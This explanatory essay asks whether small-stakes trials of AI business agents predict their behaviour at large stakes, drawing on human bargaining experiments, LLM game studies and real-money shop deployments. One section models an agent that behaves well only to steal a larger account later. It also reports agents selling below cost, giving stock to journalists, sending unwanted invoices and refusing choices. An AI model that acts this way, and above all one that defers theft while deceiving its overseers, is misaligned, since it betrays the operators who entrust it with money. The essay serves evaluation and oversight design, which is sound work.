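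People also become less willing to pay for fairness as the stakes rise. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues found in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (2011) that people are less likely to reject the same proportional offer when the sum is large. Their experiment involved 458 people in Indian villages and sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of wages.

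Rejections fell from 46% at the smallest sum to 36%, 20% and finally zero at the largest in the version of the experiment summarised in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016). The blog post *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015) reports one rejection in 24 offers at the largest sum, apparently counting every version. The experimenters had encouraged proposers to make low offers because there would otherwise have been too few low offers to study.

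Mistakes are much less sensitive to money. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi puzzles that people often get wrong. In one, participants estimate the chance that a woman with a positive cancer screening test has cancer. Most guess far too high because they overlook how rare the disease is. A correct answer earned some students a bonus of $1.30 and others $130, more than a typical participant's monthly income.

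The students with the larger bonus spent about 40% longer on each question, but they did significantly better on only one of the six types of task. They still gave wrong answers 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the task. Experts had expected the larger bonus to improve performance by about 25%.

How cautious and fair people are can change a great deal with the amount at stake, but their reasoning errors mostly remain. If agents are similar, one that fails to check its shop's costs on a $20 order would probably make the same mistake on a $20,000 order, but how much risk it takes would be harder to predict.

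### How models respond to larger numbers

Researchers can test whether small stakes can stand in for large ones more easily on language models than on people, because they can change the sums of money in a model's prompt without paying anyone.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) varied the stakes of the prisoner's dilemma in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Each of two players can cooperate or defect. Before scaling, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets no penalty and the other gets 10. Five models played ten-round games against copies of themselves, with all the penalties multiplied by a number between 0.01 and 1,000. Multiplying every penalty by the same number leaves the best strategy unchanged, so a player trying only to minimise its own penalty should have played the same way at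 every scale.

None of the models did. The table gives their lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten sizes of penalty. It also gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the prompt told a model that it was cooperative instead of selfish:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Effect of "cooperative", smallest penalties | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
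| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Claude and Gemini reversed their response to the same instruction when the numbers changed, so an instruction that works with small sums may not work with large ones. But the biggest changes occurred when the penalties were fractions, and they may have had more to do with how the models read decimals than with how much was at stake. Raising the original penalties 1,000-fold produced no consistent trend in cooperation across models. Qwen and Grok also responded strangely to the word "cooperative", so they may have misunderstood the game.

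Newer models may be more predictable. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed number of tokens, and looked for the number at which each model switched to the guarantee. A risk-neutral player, one that cares only about the average payoff, should switch at about 10. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its switching point moved more when they reworded or rearranged the question. Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

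A risk-neutral agent decides the same way at every scale, as the premise requires, so it can make decisions that are good for its owner at small stakes and bad at large ones. Suppose a coin toss wins $1,200 or loses $1,000. The average gain is $100, and a company might reasonably accept. If every amount is 1,000 times larger, a risk-neutral agent still accepts, but losing $1 million could put the company out of business.

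Choices between lotteries are also doubtful evidence of how an agent would run a business. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models on lotteries with prizes from $10 to $1 billion, and also asked them for advice on dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to give up a career and retrain. A model's lottery choices did not predict how risky its advice was, but its answers to survey questions about its own willingness to take risks did. People in the study showed a similar pattern.

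For a more direct test, an operator could take a few hundred decisions from a real shop's logs, rewrite them with larger sums and ask the same model to decide again. It would be better to increase the quantities than the prices, because multiplying every price by 1,000 would produce absurdities such as a $3,000 can of Coke. The operator could then check, for example, whether an agent that gave a 25% discount on one can would also give 25% off 1,000 cases. An agent that suspected a test might answer differently, but this would cost far less than running the test with real stock.

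### How hard counterparties try

Most counterparties are still people, so the experiments on people apply to them. Somebody who turns down an insulting share of 20 rupees may accept the same share of 20,000. A supplier might likewise ignore a pushy agent that places a $50 order but tolerate one that places a $50,000 order. A small trial could therefore understate how well the agent would do in large negotiations.

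Goodwill may not grow in proportion to the stakes. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues asked people to promise part of a possible lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. The prizes were €5, €100 and €1,000. People promised more euros as the prize grew, but the most extreme generosity disappeared. In an experiment in rural Bangladesh, reported in *Does stake size matter in trust games*, people sent a stranger a smaller share of their money when they had more of it, though the share was still substantial. An agent that relies on small favours from amused customers will probably get less help, relative to its needs, as it grows.

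Some effects of higher stakes take time to appear. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe an ultimatum experiment by Slonim and Roth in Slovakia, where the largest sum was worth 62.5 hours of wages. Inexperienced players behaved similarly at every stake, but over ten rounds, players rejected 25.6% of offers of less than half the sum at the smallest stake and 13.6% at the largest. A short trial may therefore miss changes that emerge as counterparties gain experience.

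Professional fraudsters are a bigger problem for the forecast. As Freysa's players had to consider, an attack is worth trying only if the prize times the chance of success exceeds the cost. Suppose a convincing fake supplier, with a website, references and forged documents, costs $5,000 to set up. The fraud would lose money against a $1,000 account even if it always worked. It would be profitable against a $100,000 account if it had more than a 5% chance of success, and against a $1 million account if it had more than a 0.5% chance. A snack shop doesn't attract this kind of fraud, so its results don't show whether the agent would fall for it.

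The effect on losses can be dramatic. If p(S) is the yearly chance that somebody steals an account of size S, then

expected loss = S × p(S)

If the chance of losing the whole account is 1% for a $1,000 account and 20% for a $100,000 account, the expected loss rises from $10 to $20,000. That is a 2,000-fold increase for a stake only 100 times as large. These percentages are invented, but if the chance rises at all with the stake, scaling up the small account's expected loss in proportion gives too low a forecast.

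One possible argument for small trials is that the office and newsroom shops attracted far more attacks than the value of their contents justified. An ordinary company with a much larger account might never have dozens of people trying to confuse its purchasing agent at once.

That is a good reason to take the newsroom's failures seriously, but they don't show how an agent would handle professional fraud. The journalists were amateurs who wanted a story and had no reason to hide their actions. A professional can spend months placing honest orders before sending a fraudulent invoice. But large businesses usually have better protection, such as lawyers, identity checks and accountants who query unusual payments. A $1,000 trial leaves out both the professionals and most of these defences, so it can't show which would matter more.

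### New options and a longer horizon

An agent with a large account can make mistakes that an agent with a small one can't. Claudius, which ran a vending machine, could offer someone an illegally low wage but couldn't hire them. Luna had real employees and reportedly paid the women less than the men, a problem that a vending machine trial couldn't have revealed. A larger account can also help an agent do well, because the agent can buy in bulk or pay for expert advice.

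How long a test runs also matters. Luna wrote an attendance policy and lost track of it over several months, which a 77-hour contest could not have shown. Most troubling, an agent that will run for longer may have a reason to behave well at first and cheat later.

Suppose an agent wants money for some purpose of its own and can steal whatever its operator entrusts to it. It expects the operator to shut it down afterwards, so it can steal only once. If it behaves well this month, it may get an account k times as large next month. Let d be what a dollar next month is worth to the agent compared with a dollar today, including the risk that it never gets the larger account. Stealing S today brings S. Waiting brings d × k × S on average. Waiting therefore pays when

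d × k > 1

If the next account is ten times as large, any d above 0.1 is enough. Even an agent with an 80% chance of losing its job before the promotion would do better to wait, provided it doesn't otherwise mind the delay. It would give up $1,000 now for a 20% chance of $10,000, worth $2,000 on average. The agent has a reason to keep waiting as long as the stake keeps growing at that rate, so the danger comes when it expects no more large increases.

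At that point the agent has to compare the theft with what it would gain by staying honest. If an honest month is worth h to it, and it discounts each later month by d, an honest future is worth

h + d × h + d² × h + … = h / (1 − d)

With h = $5,000 and d = 0.9, this comes to $50,000, so stealing a $100,000 account would pay but stealing a $40,000 one would not. A cautious operator would want to stop raising the stake before the theft becomes worth more than the job. That point is hard to locate in practice because nobody knows what an honest month is worth to a language model, or whether it is worth anything.

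The economist Joel Watson has modeled a similar problem in human partnerships, where each partner is unsure whether the other wants to cooperate or betray, and the stakes can grow over time. Starting small helps because a partner who is eager to betray may do it while little is at risk. Partners who want a lasting relationship can then build one if the stakes rise gradually, even when they begin with little trust. If the stakes rise too fast, a partner who intends to betray can wait for a bigger reward. A jump from $1,000 to $10,000 would be fast by this standard.

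No published account of the main real-money deployments describes an agent that behaved well in order to cheat later with more money. The agents that sent unwanted invoices or gave away their stock did so early and openly, unlike an agent waiting for larger stakes. The nearest case is GPT-5.6 Sol's pricing trick in Andon Labs' simulated vending contest, but Sol was waiting for its rivals to commit themselves rather than for more money.

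Current agents may have no lasting aims of this kind, and so nothing to wait for. The deployments can't show whether agents have such aims, because few of the agents had reason to expect a much larger account after good behaviour. An honest agent and one behaving well only until it got a larger account would also have produced the same clean record.

Researchers could test whether agents behave well with small sums because they expect larger ones later. They could give two groups of agents the same chance to cheat, telling one that the job ends today and the other that an account ten times larger follows next month. More cheating in the first group would suggest that agents hold back when they expect a larger account. It wouldn't prove this, because the word "ends" might affect a model in other ways. Simulated money would be enough for this test, although an agent that recognised it as a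 test might behave well in either group.

### Losses that outgrow the stake

Even if the agent, its counterparties and its options stayed the same, its losses might not grow in proportion to the stakes, because large orders move the market price against the trader. As a rule of thumb, this effect grows with the square root of the order's size. By that rule, Claude's 0.62-bitcoin order in Alpha Arena cost it about $6 by moving the price. An order 1,000 times larger would move the price about 32 times as far and apply that worse price to 1,000 times as many bitcoin, so it would cost about $190,000, roughly 32,000 times as much.

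Refilling a small account between trials can also hide a dangerous strategy. A bet that gains 60% or loses 50% with equal probability gains 5% on average, so an agent that makes it in many separate $1,000 accounts looks profitable. But if one agent repeatedly stakes its whole balance on the same bet, a win followed by a loss turns $1,000 into $800, and ten wins and ten losses leave only about $107. A risk-neutral agent would keep betting, because the average across all possible sequences still rises as a few very lucky agents become rich. An operator with one large account, however, will probably lose most of it.

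Some acts, such as paying in cryptocurrency or deleting somebody's records, can't be reversed. The harm an agent does to others may also depend little on the size of its account, as the invoices from Bottleneck Labs' agents showed. That harm could grow quickly if the agent had more customers and better access to their money.

Running many copies of one model also creates a risk that they all fail together. Suppose 1,000 copies manage $1,000 each, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing everything. If the failures are independent, about ten accounts fail in a typical year, and the operator will practically never lose more than 30. If one weakness makes every copy fail at once, the operator loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and the whole $1 million in the other. The expected loss is $10,000 a year in both cases, but only the first is easy to insure or absorb. Copies can react alike even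 when they cannot communicate, as the traders in DX Terminal Pro did when they rushed into the same token.

A one-year trial of that second fleet would look perfect 99 times out of 100, even though the rare loss would make up most of the operator's expected costs.

### What a clean record is worth

There is a simple way to calculate how much a record without failures can rule out. If an agent fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

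(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. An operator might accept that rate if each failure cost $100, but at $1 million per failure it would mean an average loss of $30,000 per trial. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that the agent will face the same conditions later. If 30,000 trials come from copies of the agent whose failures have a correlation of only 0.01, they are equivalent to roughly 100 independent trials, and the bound goes back up to about 3%. Trials against friendly office workers, however many the agent completes without failure, cannot bound its failure rate against professional fraudsters.

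Failures are much more informative than clean trials. If an agent is either sound, with a 0.1% failure rate, or unsound, with a 5% failure rate, a single failure multiplies the odds that it is unsound by 50. Twenty clean trials multiply the odds that it is sound by only about 2.7, and it would take about 78 to offset one failure. Even 78 would be no evidence of soundness if the unsound agent is one that waits to cheat, because it behaves just as well as the sound one until the stake is large enough.

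An agent's failure in a small trial usually carries over to a large deployment better than a success does, because most differences between the two make the trial easier. If journalists can persuade an agent to give away a PlayStation, a professional with more to gain could presumably persuade it to give away something more valuable, unless the operator changes the agent or its scaffold first. If the agent had resisted the journalists, the professional might still have succeeded.

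A failure at small stakes doesn't always predict failure at large ones. Anthropic's office agent sold goods below cost, but it improved once its tools showed the costs, so the earlier failures no longer described the later system. An agent might also take less care over a $3 snack than over a $3 million contract, although Enke and colleagues' results suggest that more care wouldn't always help. A success can be strong evidence if the trial was harder than the real job. For example, withstanding thousands of well-paid attempts to steal its money is stronger evidence of an agent's ability than running a quiet shop for a year.

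### Raising the stakes gradually

An operator can raise the stake from $1,000 to $1 million in steps and look for trouble at each one, which replaces one large extrapolation with several smaller ones. Attackers who ignore $1,000 may appear at $10,000, when the operator could still afford the loss. More money also gives the agent new options, and the operator can find out which ones it misuses before the misuse becomes expensive.

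A responsible schedule would be slow. Suppose the operator will accept an average loss of at most $10 per decision, and a failed decision loses the whole amount at risk. The 3/n bound then gives the number of clean decisions needed before moving to each level:

| Amount at risk per decision | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 300 |
| $10,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
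| $100,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

Each tenfold increase in the amount at stake requires a record ten times as long. Operators tend to replace a model within months, often before it could have made 30,000 important decisions, and the new model needs its own record. Some of the old record may carry over if the scaffold's limits prevented the failures, since those limits still apply.

Gradual increases also don't deter an agent from waiting unless each increase is small. If the agent is otherwise patient and has a 90% chance of reaching each new step, d is 0.9. Doubling the stake at each step gives d × k = 1.8, so the agent still gains by waiting. To remove the incentive to wait, each increase would have to be less than about 11%. With increases of 10%, going from $1,000 to $1 million takes 73 steps. Most companies would find that too slow, although they could skip the gradual increases if they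 had other good evidence that the agent has no plans of its own.

None of the main deployments has followed a planned schedule like this with the same agent. The newsroom shop relaxed its spending controls only slightly during the test. Andon Labs moved from office fridges to a shop with a $100,000 budget, but it also changed the model, the business and the tools. Its results therefore show what happens in a bigger business, but not how one agent's behaviour changes as its stake grows.

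### Prizes and paid opponents

A larger prize can attract stronger attackers without giving the agent more money to manage. For example, a shop with $1,000 in stock could offer $100,000 to anyone who persuades its agent to reveal a secret number, and leave the reward out of the agent's instructions. Researchers could then study the effect of attackers trying harder separately from the effect of giving the agent a larger balance.

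The prize task would have to resemble the agent's real job, though. An agent may guard a secret number well and still approve a fake invoice, because paying invoices is part of its work. Contest rules also normally forbid bribery, threats and stolen passwords, which criminals might use, so an unclaimed prize doesn't show whether those attacks would work.

Paying opponents directly makes it easier to know who tried and how hard. An operator could hire experienced fraud investigators for a month and let them keep a share of whatever they take, like the paid suppliers suggested for Vending-Bench. Automated attackers can add thousands of cheaper attempts, but human experts may try a forged contract or a patient plan that the attack software's designers never considered. Hiring them tests the agent's resistance much better than waiting for a criminal to notice a small shop, but it reveals little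 about whether the agent itself is waiting to cheat.

The operator can also make the large account more like the small one. Suppose software lets an agent spend no more than $1,000 a day from a $1 million account, and a person checks the spending every three days. The agent can then steal at most $3,000 before a check. That is too little to repay the $5,000 fake supplier. The agent also can't place a ruinous bet, and it would need 1,000 days to steal everything. If the operator runs many copies, the limit has to cover their combined spending. But the limit also prevents the agent from signing a $50,000 contract without asking someone, and the company may have wanted the agent for that kind of work.
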